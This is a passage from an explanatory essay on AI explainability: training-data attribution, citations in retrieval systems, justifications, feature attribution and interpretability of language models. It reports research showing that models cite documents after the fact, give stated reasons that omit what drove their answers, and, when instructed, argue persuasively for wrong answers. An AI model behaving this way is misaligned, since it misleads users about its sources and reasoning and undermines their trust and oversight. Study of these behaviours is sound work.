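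Even an exact calculation of a training example's effect would leave some problems. Training involves chance, so retraining without the example can change an output for unrelated reasons. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from the fifty together.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on small language models. They trained each model once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. Then they selected the test items that only the model trained on the full collection got right, since the removed sentences had presumably made the difference. They counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed. For constructions such as "There are few cars", the share reached 86 per cent. For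 words such as "himself", it was at most 30 per cent in the largest model, and for facts it was at most 35 per cent with one collection and 26 per cent with Wikipedia.

The remaining sentences were often loosely relevant. In one Wikipedia analysis, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for questions such as which country Paris is the capital of mentioned only one of the two places. These sentences may well have influenced the model, because a model is more likely to produce a name that appears very often in its training text. Removing the sentences that stated the facts reduced the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on facts with enough support in its training text, so for many facts there may be no particular passage to find.

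*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in a larger model, with 8 billion weights. Its influence method was best at finding the passages that affected the model's predictions, but BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that does not use the model, was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. The two sets of passages came closer together as models and training data grew, so the percentages from Sindlinger's small models may not hold for the largest ones.

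Comparisons have not settled which attribution method to use. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the published results as conflicting, with keyword search ahead of influence methods on some benchmarks and behind on others. Checking an attribution by retraining also takes a lot of computation. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 GPU hours for this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of grammar. The choice of method matters most when money or blame depends on the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the influence they want to claim.

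### Matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps the stretches with the least common words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by how closely they resemble the whole conversation. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers built a sorted index of the data in advance.

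In one example, OLMo generated the text "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the words and listed documents that contain them, often with a link to the original web page, so a user could judge whether the source was reliable. In another example, OLMoTrace found a line of arithmetic from a competition problem, including the answer of 210, in the data from the last stage of OLMo's training.

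A match establishes that the document was in the training data and shares some wording with the output. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the model got the sentence from the document, or treating the document as supporting evidence for what the model wrote. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, from other documents or by combining common phrases. Finding out whether the document made a difference would require retraining the model without it, or a good estimate of the result. In database terms, a match resembles where-provenance without proof that anything was copied, and influence functions are an attempt at why-provenance.

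Matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether code could be traced to its origin after its variables were renamed. Each new name breaks the matching text into shorter pieces, which many other files also contain. OLMoTrace did well on windows of 7 tokens, but on windows of more than 15 its ranking score was about 30 to 45 points below a rival method's.

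The matched words may not be the important ones either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's moral judgments. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision itself. Part of the difference is probably due to the decision being much shorter than the reasoning. Still, someone tracing a judgment this way would mostly find the origins of the phrases around it.

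### Citations in generated answers

Many systems now search for documents before they answer, add the documents to the language model's prompt, and have the model cite them. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The citations are self-reports, like a chain of thought, so they may not give the true provenance of each statement.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also received the document and the document causally affected the statement. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but the model may have known the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed,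 which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and the citation would look the same whether or not the model had used the document to reach its answer. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, for post-rationalization. They took phrases that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to another document, without any surrounding facts, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if the document was random, 57 per cent if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

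The paper's abstract claims, based on the highest figure, that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it measures how often one model cites a planted phrase in a document already on the topic, not how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The results still show that the model often cites a document because the right words occur in it, which is good reason to doubt that its citations show what it relied on.

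Correctness is easier to measure, because this requires only the claim and the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a way to do this for deep-research agents, which search for sources, read them and write long reports with citations. A program extracts every claim-citation pair from a report, fetches the source and scores the pair on three dimensions.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports results for a small agent of this kind. Sources supported 45 per cent of the claims that cited them, and 58 per cent when the model saw more of each source. The rates were no better when the researchers supplied the right sources (37 and 58 per cent), so the model also needed to see enough of each source. When it ran its own searches, the agent cited only about 40 per cent of the evidence it should have cited. A larger system may do better. The paper calls its measure of support faithfulness,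 but in Wallat's terms it is correctness, because a supported claim could still have come from the model's memory.

### Sources and trust in CALO

CALO, an office assistant from a large DARPA research programme, helped with tasks such as email and to-do lists. Its explanation component grew out of the Inference Web framework. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) reports a study of what affected test users' trust in CALO. It identifies eight themes, including provenance, transparency and the handling of users' expectations, and concludes that explanations could address most of the users' concerns.

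Glass and colleagues set out to find themes in users' experience and to draw design guidelines from them. Such a study can show that people link access to sources with trust, but measuring how much trust sources add would require comparing users who have them with users who don't. Chari and colleagues therefore went too far when they later summarized the study as showing that most users' trust "increased significantly" once the system included provenance and took account of context.

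More trust is also not always an improvement, because if the mere presence of sources reassures people, bad citations will reassure them too. Users of Command R+ could not have seen that a citation had followed a planted phrase.

### What a source record can explain

Chari and colleagues want every explanation to include provenance, but provenance may not be an explanation by itself, because a perfect record of sources can accompany a bad inference. Suppose a bug makes the clinic's program multiply BMI by 0.08 without first subtracting 25. Patient B's score becomes 1.60 + 2.00 + 0.06 = 3.66, and the program flags a patient who should have scored 1.66. The reading came from a certified laboratory, the weights came from the statistician, and every row of the PROV chain is accurate. The chain doesn't reveal the mistake, but the trace would make it obvious.

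The boundary between provenance and reasoning traces depends partly on how finely someone divides the activities. PROV would let the clinic record a more detailed chain that lists each multiplication as a separate activity with its own inputs and outputs, and the error would then appear. But that record would explain the error because it contained a reasoning trace.

Provenance explains an output when something about the output's origin affected the result. For example, if a laboratory swaps two blood samples, the program may flag a healthy patient even though its arithmetic is correct and its trace looks fine. The swap explains why the model flagged the patient. In other cases, provenance only helps the reader check the output.

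Accountability depends on provenance even when the information is true. One of W3C's examples is a celebrity article that drew on intercepted voicemails. Such an article might be accurate and soundly reasoned throughout, and only the record of its sources would show what was wrong with it. At the clinic, the chain identifies the technician, the laboratory and the statistician, so a patient who disputes a flag can find out whom to ask about each part.

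People can also follow the same links forwards to make corrections. If the laboratory finds that a machine gave false readings for a week, the clinic can look up every score that used one of them and recalculate it. If the false readings were among the 2,000 records behind the weights, every score calculated with those weights is in doubt, and the statistician has to refit the formula. Refitting three weights takes little work, but a large language model would need another training run, and existing attribution methods are not reliable enough to show which outputs the bad data had affected.

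## Justifications

Patient A's trace shows how the invented clinic's program calculated 2.54, and a source record shows where the measurements and weights came from. A physician with both could still wonder whether a patient who scores 2.54 is at risk. A justification gives reasons to accept the result, whether or not the program used them to reach it.

People use the word "justification" in three ways. Usually it means a case for thinking a result is right, such as medical evidence that patients like patient A often develop diabetes. In formal logic, it means a minimal set of statements from which a conclusion follows, and it can be valid even when the statements are false. In law and public administration, it means the account an institution owes someone it has made a decision about, such as a bank's reasons for refusing a loan.

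A reason can support a result without having produced it. If patient A's parents both had diabetes, that would be a good medical reason to follow up the flag, even though the formula doesn't use family history. A sentence about the parents can therefore be sound as a reason to accept the flag, but it would mislead a reader who took it as the cause of the flag.

### Swartout's digitalis program

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) is the best-known attempt to give a program reasons for its own rules. It started from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT expert system that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a poisonous one, so the program lowered the dose for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive to the drug.

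One cause of sensitivity is a high level of calcium in the blood serum. The program could print the steps it used to check for this. If serum calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. The printout was faithful to the program because the explanation routines translated it directly from the code.

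The printout did not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. Both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Together they can bring on ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. The programmer needed this knowledge to write the rule, but the program ran just as well without it. Swartout compares the program to someone who bakes a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

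In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud as they used it. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer the question himself: the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could explain how it had calculated a target, but it could not answer a question like this.

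Swartout's remedy was to build XPLAIN, a system that generated the advisor's code from medical knowledge and recorded how it did so. He rejected the more obvious remedy of writing the medical reason next to each rule as fixed text, because a programmer can change the rule and forget to update the text, and because someone has to anticipate every question.

XPLAIN started with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contained facts about causes, for example that high calcium, low potassium and increased digitalis each increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation. The domain principles were general methods for treating patients. An automatic programmer, which Swartout called the writer, combined them as follows:

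1. It took the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
2. It found a domain principle for that goal. The principle applies when some finding in a patient causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes. Its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and to maintain the dose otherwise.
3. It searched the domain model for findings that fit this pattern, and both high calcium and low potassium did.
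4. It made a copy of the method for each finding and continued to break down the steps until it reached operations that were built into the system.

The writer saved the resulting tree of goals. When the new advisor asked for a patient's potassium level and the physician typed "why?", XPLAIN looked up the goal above that step, the principle that had put the step there, and the causal facts that had matched the principle, then turned them into English. It explained that the system was anticipating poisoning, that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, and that the system would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. When the physician next asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

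XPLAIN generated each rule from the same medical reasons it used to justify the rule, so the code and its justification always matched. Without the causal link between calcium and automaticity, for example, its program writer would never have generated the calcium rule. But a false causal link in the domain model would have led to both a bad rule and a convincing argument for it.

Recording the reasons for a rule also makes it easier to question. The old program listed checks for thyroid function, advanced age, calcium and potassium without giving reasons, as if all four made the heart more sensitive to the drug. Swartout later concluded that thyroid function and age mostly affect how quickly the kidneys remove it.

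XPLAIN's justifications gave a reason for lowering the dose but not for the size of the reduction, so a physician could still ask why the factor was 0.75 and not 0.6. Wick reports that the information seemed to suit the engineers who build expert systems better than the people who use them. The method also requires that someone can state the principles in advance. When a statistician fits weights to data, or a company trains a neural network, there may be no such principles to record.

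### Minimal justifications in logic

A logical reasoner works from a collection of statements, K. A set of statements J is a justification for a conclusion c if J is part of K, c follows from J, and c no longer follows if any statement is removed from J. Suppose the clinic's database contains three invented statements about another patient:

1. Patient C takes insulin and has kidney disease.
2. Anyone who takes insulin or has kidney disease needs a yearly blood test.
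3. Anyone who needs a yearly blood test gets a reminder letter.

The conclusion that patient C needs a yearly blood test follows from the first two statements together, but not from either one alone. These two statements are therefore its justification, and the statement about the letter is irrelevant.

No whole statement can be removed from this justification, but the statements contain more than the conclusion needs. Horridge and colleagues addressed this problem in 2008 by defining laconic justifications, in which no statement has a superfluous part and each part is as weak as it can be. This example has two. One is that patient C takes insulin and anyone who takes insulin needs the test. The other is that patient C has kidney disease and anyone with kidney disease needs the test. The original justification hid the fact that there are two independent reasons. If patient C stopped taking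 insulin, someone who had read only the first laconic justification might cancel the test, although the patient would still need it because of kidney disease. Chari and colleagues cite this work as a response to justifications that are too much for people to take in.

The same idea applies to patient A. A glucose of 140, a BMI of 33 and an age of 50 are enough for the flag, but the age is more specific than necessary. Glucose and BMI contribute 2.24, so the score stays at 2.0 or above if the age term is at least −0.24, which means an age of at least 32. The conditions "glucose at least 140, BMI at least 33 and age at least 32" are therefore enough for the flag, so patient A's exact age hardly mattered. Other sets of conditions would also be enough, since a higher age would allow a lower glucose.

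A system can also make a long justification manageable by revealing it in stages. Chari and colleagues describe AIR, a rule language from MIT. Its developers translated parts of a Massachusetts law on disability discrimination into rules and applied them to a log of phone calls in which a company had refused a customer a service because of a disability. A user who clicked "Why?" saw a short description and its premises, and further clicks added the rest of the argument.

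A logical justification may differ from the steps the reasoner took. Many reasoners test a conclusion by assuming that it is false and looking for a contradiction. Separate software then removes statements one at a time to find a minimal set that still implies the conclusion. A justification also does not provide evidence that its statements are true. If the clinic had recorded patient C's insulin and kidney disease by mistake, the conclusion would be wrong, but its justification would still be logically valid.

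### Justifications written after the result

A trained model usually has neither an explicit set of rules nor a record like XPLAIN's, so another program has to write the justification afterwards. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) describes an early system of this kind. The system combined information about a prediction with knowledge of the subject to write a justification in ordinary language for people without training in machine learning. In an experiment, these justifications helped people judge which predictions were accurate.

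Language models have made such texts easy to produce. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that turn the output of an explainer method into a narrative. One such method is SHAP, which scores the features of an input. In Explingo, one language model writes the narrative and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The other system, XAIStories, can also work from counterfactual explanations. General users found its narratives more convincing than the original explanations about nine times out of ten.

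Readers can at least check a narrative of this kind against the feature scores. They lose that check when a language model makes a prediction and then writes its own reasons for it. The reasons may be related to how the model reached the prediction, or the model may have written them to fit an answer it had already chosen. Tests of chains of thought have found many cases in which the stated reasons left out what had changed the answer.

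### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

If good arguments were much easier to write for true answers than for false ones, justifications would help people even when they did not match the model's computation. Several recent experiments have tested whether people can distinguish arguments for true answers from arguments for false ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong. They adopted its answer more often when it gave an explanation, which made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an explanation but no cited sources, participants answered correctly 78.2 per cent of the time when the model was right and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up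 question that might have revealed a mistake.

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some saw no explanation of the prediction, while others saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive one. After each of the 20 test cases, participants learned whether their own answer had been right.

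The explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. In exploratory analyses, which need confirmation, the more persuasive explanations also appeared to slow people down and make them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model. The researchers had told the model to always argue for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

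People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent. True arguments had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their answers. Conversations were considerably more persuasive than a hint that gave only the assistant's answer, so people were responding to more than the answer itself.

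Jones and colleagues chose these questions partly because people tended to get them wrong. Students in an earlier trial scored 47 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing. The results therefore apply best to people who need advice on a subject they don't know well, although that is when many people turn to an AI system. The assistants were also trying to persuade, which an ordinary assistant may not be. Justifications from older expert systems also persuaded people, such as the auditors whom Ye and Johnson tested in 1995.

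### Rationalization and the checkable argument

Critics call a justification a rationalization when someone constructs it to defend a result reached in another way. Their main complaint is that it hides the real cause. For example, a lender's model might reject an applicant because of a postcode closely linked to ethnicity, while the letter to the applicant gives a short credit history as the reason. The credit history may be short, and may even be a good reason for caution, but the applicant would not know that the postcode decided the outcome.

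Rationalizations are also too easy to produce. A capable language model can write a reasonable case for flagging patient B, whose glucose is 140, and an equally reasonable case against it, based on a BMI of 25 and an age of 42. If it can argue well for either answer, a good argument is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

The usual reply is that an argument should be judged on its merits, not its origin. A mathematician may guess a theorem and only later find a proof, and nobody rejects the proof because it played no part in the guess. Wick makes a similar point about experts, who often can't remember every step of their reasoning and so reconstruct an explanation from partial memories and textbook knowledge. He suggests that this may be why human explanations are so good. Trying to justify a rule that a program has learned from experience may also reveal exceptions that the learning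 process missed.

This reply is convincing for proofs, because a reader who checks every step doesn't need to trust the writer. Most justifications of AI outputs are less complete. They consist of facts that make a result more likely, and the writer can choose those facts selectively. The case for flagging patient B could still mislead the reader by omitting the BMI, even if every sentence in it were true. The reply also depends on readers being able to check the argument, but participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues rarely could, and many accepted bad arguments.

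A justification written after the result is useful when the reader knows the subject, can verify the facts and can also see the evidence against the result. For example, a patient who wants to know whether to worry about diabetes can use a sound medical argument from any source. But such a justification cannot establish what caused the result, so it is not enough for a loan applicant who suspects discrimination and needs to know what the lender's model used.

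### Reasons an institution owes

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice ruled on what that right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

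Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and argued that further details were a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information it disclosed suggested that CK was creditworthy, although the assessment had found the opposite.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one based on equal weights, the company had to explain the difference. A plausible account of how someone might have assessed CK would therefore not be enough. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons that led to those decisions.

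The explanation also has to be understandable. The Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. It suggested that telling the person how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

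The ruling requires companies to disclose their principles, but not to show that the principles are good. Telling patient A that a glucose level below 126.5 would have avoided the flag is the kind of explanation the Court suggested, but it gives no reason to think the flag was medically sensible. The patient would have to argue that it was not.

*Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) argues that the GDPR goes further and requires causal explanations, descriptions of the system, and justifications of why a decision is good, including justifications based on what the law permits or requires. In the paper's example, a father in Italy wants an automated system to delete his 14-year-old son's WhatsApp account. The system refuses because the GDPR lets children consent for themselves at 16 but allows countries to lower that age, and Italy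 has lowered it to 14. The father can tell from this justification which rule to object to if he disagrees with the law. The 2025 ruling does not adopt the paper's three-part scheme.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would probably not help patient A if a physician decided what to do about the flag. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person or organization bases on an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and access to essential services, but it would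 not obviously cover a clinic's diabetes score. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the Act. In July 2026, lawmakers amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties of the companies that make and use those systems, until 2 December 2027. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they did so because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules are not yet in force, so it is unclear how much anyone can demand under it before December 2027.

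The European consumer organization BEUC (2026), in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, argues that the 2025 ruling should guide how authorities interpret Article 86. It wants explanations to give people enough information to recognize a breach of the law and complain about it, and warns that the right could otherwise become a formality. The argument is reasonable, since Article 86 and the GDPR both use the word "meaningful", but the ruling interprets only the GDPR. A court could read Article 86 more narrowly, because the article mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

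### What would justify patient A's flag

The clinic needs one justification for the weights in its formula and another for the threshold of 2.0. Medicine provides reasons for the direction of each weight. High blood glucose is the defining sign of diabetes, excess body weight makes the body respond less well to insulin, and the most common form of the disease becomes more frequent with age.

None of this explains why the number is 0.04. The formula treats one unit of BMI as equivalent to 2 milligrams per decilitre of glucose, since 0.08 is twice 0.04, and knowing how insulin works isn't enough to determine whether that ratio is right. XPLAIN's justifications had the same gap for the number 0.75. The clinic would need data to fill the gap. It could apply the formula to patients whose records the statistician had not used, and check whether those with higher scores developed diabetes more often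 and whether other weights would have predicted it better.

Even perfect weights would not justify the threshold, which also depends on the harm that each kind of mistake causes. Let p be the probability that a patient will develop diabetes, M the harm of missing a case, and F the harm of an unnecessary follow-up. Flagging the patient has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging has an expected harm of p × M. Flagging is therefore better when

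p > F / (F + M)

If the clinic considers a missed case nine times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up, it should flag patients whose risk is above 1/10. The score is not a probability, so the clinic has to find out from its records which score corresponds to that risk. The threshold of 2.0 would be justified if 20 of 200 earlier patients with scores close to 2.0 developed diabetes, and the share was lower below 2.0 and higher above it. If the follow-up became more unpleasant, so that a missed case was only four times as harmful, the clinic should flag only patients whose risk is above 1/5. The threshold would then have to rise, even though the disease and the weights had not changed.

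Medical research can help estimate these harms, but it can't determine how to weigh one patient's missed diagnosis against another's needless worry. The clinic has to make that judgement and be prepared to defend it to its patients.

Perhaps the statistician picked 2.0 because it was a round number, and the clinic worked out the argument about harms only after patient A complained. The argument would then be a rationalization if the clinic presented it as how it chose the threshold. If the figures were right, it would still be a good reason to keep using 2.0, and an honest reply to patient A would give the argument and say that the clinic thought of it later.

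## Intuitions about how a model works

A physician who has used the invented clinic's model for a year can probably guess most of its flags without looking at the formula, knowing that high glucose usually leads to a flag and that a high BMI can change the result. This knowledge is an intuition, the only one of the five types named for its effect on the reader. Chari and colleagues say that several quite different techniques produce intuitions, including simple models that stand in for complex ones and labels for the parts of a neural network.

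An intuition does not require knowledge of the mechanism. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes Kulesza and co-workers' distinction between functional and structural mental models. Someone with a functional model of a lamp knows that flipping the switch turns it on, while someone with a structural model also knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament. The physician has a functional understanding of the clinic's model.

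### The prediction test

An intuition should let the reader predict what the model will do in a new case, which researchers call simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose explanation for its refusals is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor rule to follow, but if the explanation is accurate, it is a very good explanation, because anyone who reads it can tell which prompts the model will refuse.

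The test needs a baseline because readers can predict many outputs without an explanation. Suppose the physician predicts the result correctly for 14 of 20 patients before seeing an explanation and for 17 afterwards. We can credit the explanation with the three additional correct predictions, an improvement of 15 percentage points.

Most of the first 14 correct answers would come from the physician's intuitions about diabetes, not about the model. The two are easy to confuse when a model is mostly sensible, because they lead to different predictions only where the model does something a physician would not. A good test therefore includes such cases, for example a 90-year-old patient with a glucose of 105 and a BMI of 30. A physician might well expect no flag, because the glucose is only slightly raised. But the formula adds 0.03 for every year over 40 without limit, so the score is 0.20 +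 0.40 + 1.50 = 2.10, which leads to a flag.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers and asked them to predict the outputs of other models that classified texts, for example by the profession of the person described. Some readers received only a description of the task and the names of the categories, yet they predicted more than 70 per cent of the outputs on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the right answer would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the readers had to match at least 40 per cent of the errors, although they had never seen the classifier at work. They could presumably do this because many models misclassify the same texts.

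### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Feature attribution divides an output among the input features. The most popular way of doing this uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a feature j, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that does not include j, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and all the others have the values of a reference patient. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature j also switches to the patient's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of switching in which exactly the features in S come before j. The Shapley value is thus the average change in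 the output that a feature causes, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one by one.

Take a reference patient with a glucose of 100, a BMI of 25 and an age of 40, whose score is 0. Patient A's contributions are as follows:

| Feature | Reference | Patient A | Contribution | Share of 2.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 100 | 140 | 1.60 | 63% |
| BMI | 25 | 33 | 0.64 | 25% |
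| Age | 40 | 50 | 0.30 | 12% |

The averaging makes no difference here, because the formula adds three terms and each term changes by the same amount in any order. Averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the clinic added 0.40 to the score of anyone with both a glucose above 130 and a BMI above 30. Switching patient A's glucose before the BMI would add 1.60, and switching it after the BMI would add 2.00. Each happens in half of the orders, so glucose would contribute 1.80. BMI would likewise contribute 0.84, and age would still contribute 0.30. The total is 2.94, patient A's new score.

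Shapley values add up to the difference between the patient's output and the reference output. But the number of groups doubles with every feature, so nobody can calculate the output for every group when a model has hundreds of features. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) estimates the values from a sample of the groups. It usually replaces the single reference patient with an average over the training data. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used SHAP to explain a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. The reference was 32 per cent, the share of borrowers in the data who had defaulted. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points.

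Every contribution depends on the reference, so glucose's 63 per cent contribution describes patient A compared with one particular person. It does not measure how important glucose is to the model. With another patient as the reference, the same calculation becomes the basis for a contrastive explanation.

### Local surrogates

LIME makes many randomly altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words from a text, and fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on them. Copies closer to the original input get more weight in the fit. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

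For the clinic's score, LIME would produce coefficients close to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.03. These are rates of change, while Shapley values are amounts. Patient A can learn from LIME's glucose coefficient how much the score would fall if glucose were one unit lower, and from the Shapley value how much of the score came from glucose.

LIME's explanation depends heavily on the size of the random changes. Suppose the clinic applies LIME to the flag instead of the score, and the copies differ from patient A by at most 5 units of glucose, 1 unit of BMI and 2 years of age. The lowest possible score among them is 2.54 − 0.20 − 0.08 − 0.06 = 2.20, so the model flags every copy. LIME then gives all three measurements a coefficient of zero, as if none of them affected the flag. Larger changes would take some copies below 2.0 and produce positive coefficients. Both explanations correctly describe the area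 they cover, but a physician who saw only one would form quite a different idea of the model depending on which one it was.

### Representative examples

A system can also show cases and let the reader generalize from them. The clinic could print a page with three typical patients the model flagged, three typical ones it did not flag, and two close to the threshold. Someone has to choose these cases, and Chari and colleagues describe a method for this by Yang and co-workers called Bayesian Teaching, which uses probability to choose the data points most likely to lead to the model's conclusion.

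Examples are easy to read, but they don't show which of their features matter. If the three flagged patients all happened to be over 60, a physician might conclude that the model relies mainly on age, even if glucose accounted for most of their scores.

They can also improve people's opinion of a system more than their knowledge of it. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and co-workers in which 1,150 people used a website where an AI guessed what they were drawing. People who were shown similar drawings as an explanation felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Examples that compared their drawing with other categories did not always have this effect, because they exposed the AI's limitations. But people who have seen a system's limitations can probably better predict its next mistake.

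### Concepts inside the network

People can't easily form an intuition about a model from thousands of scores for single pixels or words. Concept-based methods instead search the activity inside a network for ideas people already have, such as "striped" or "Texas".

Bau and co-workers developed network dissection, an early method for image models. They assembled a large collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts and textures. For each unit, they found the areas of the pictures that activated it most strongly and compared these with the marked areas. They labelled a unit "lamp" if it responded mainly where there were lamps.

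Many units do not fit this scheme because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of many units as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A feature is more likely than a unit to correspond to one recognizable idea. Researchers usually name it after the texts or images that activate it most.

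Attribution graphs, which showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, are made of such features. To make a graph, researchers at Anthropic first built a version of the network with some parts replaced by sparse features. They ran a prompt through it, recorded the active features, calculated how strongly each one affected later features and the output, and removed the weak links. Then they checked the result by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and the graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

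The graphs support some useful intuitions about language models. A model can take an intermediate step, such as Dallas to Texas, without writing it down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming poem, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the line. A model's description of its own method can also be wrong, as in the addition example. But the researchers reported a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt took them hours to analyse. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some earlier words more than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and was a small model for its time, so these findings are a reason to look for similar processes in the much larger models of 2026, but they don't prove that those models have them.

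A recognizable concept may also help little in predicting a model's outputs. Poché and colleagues compared several ways of extracting concepts from a model that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons. A sparse autoencoder produced a concept for dentists that included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". An older mathematical technique produced "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted as evidence against the person being a dentist. Language models that read these explanations predicted the model's outputs equally well with both, with an average score of 71.2 per cent.

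### Attributions that do not track the model

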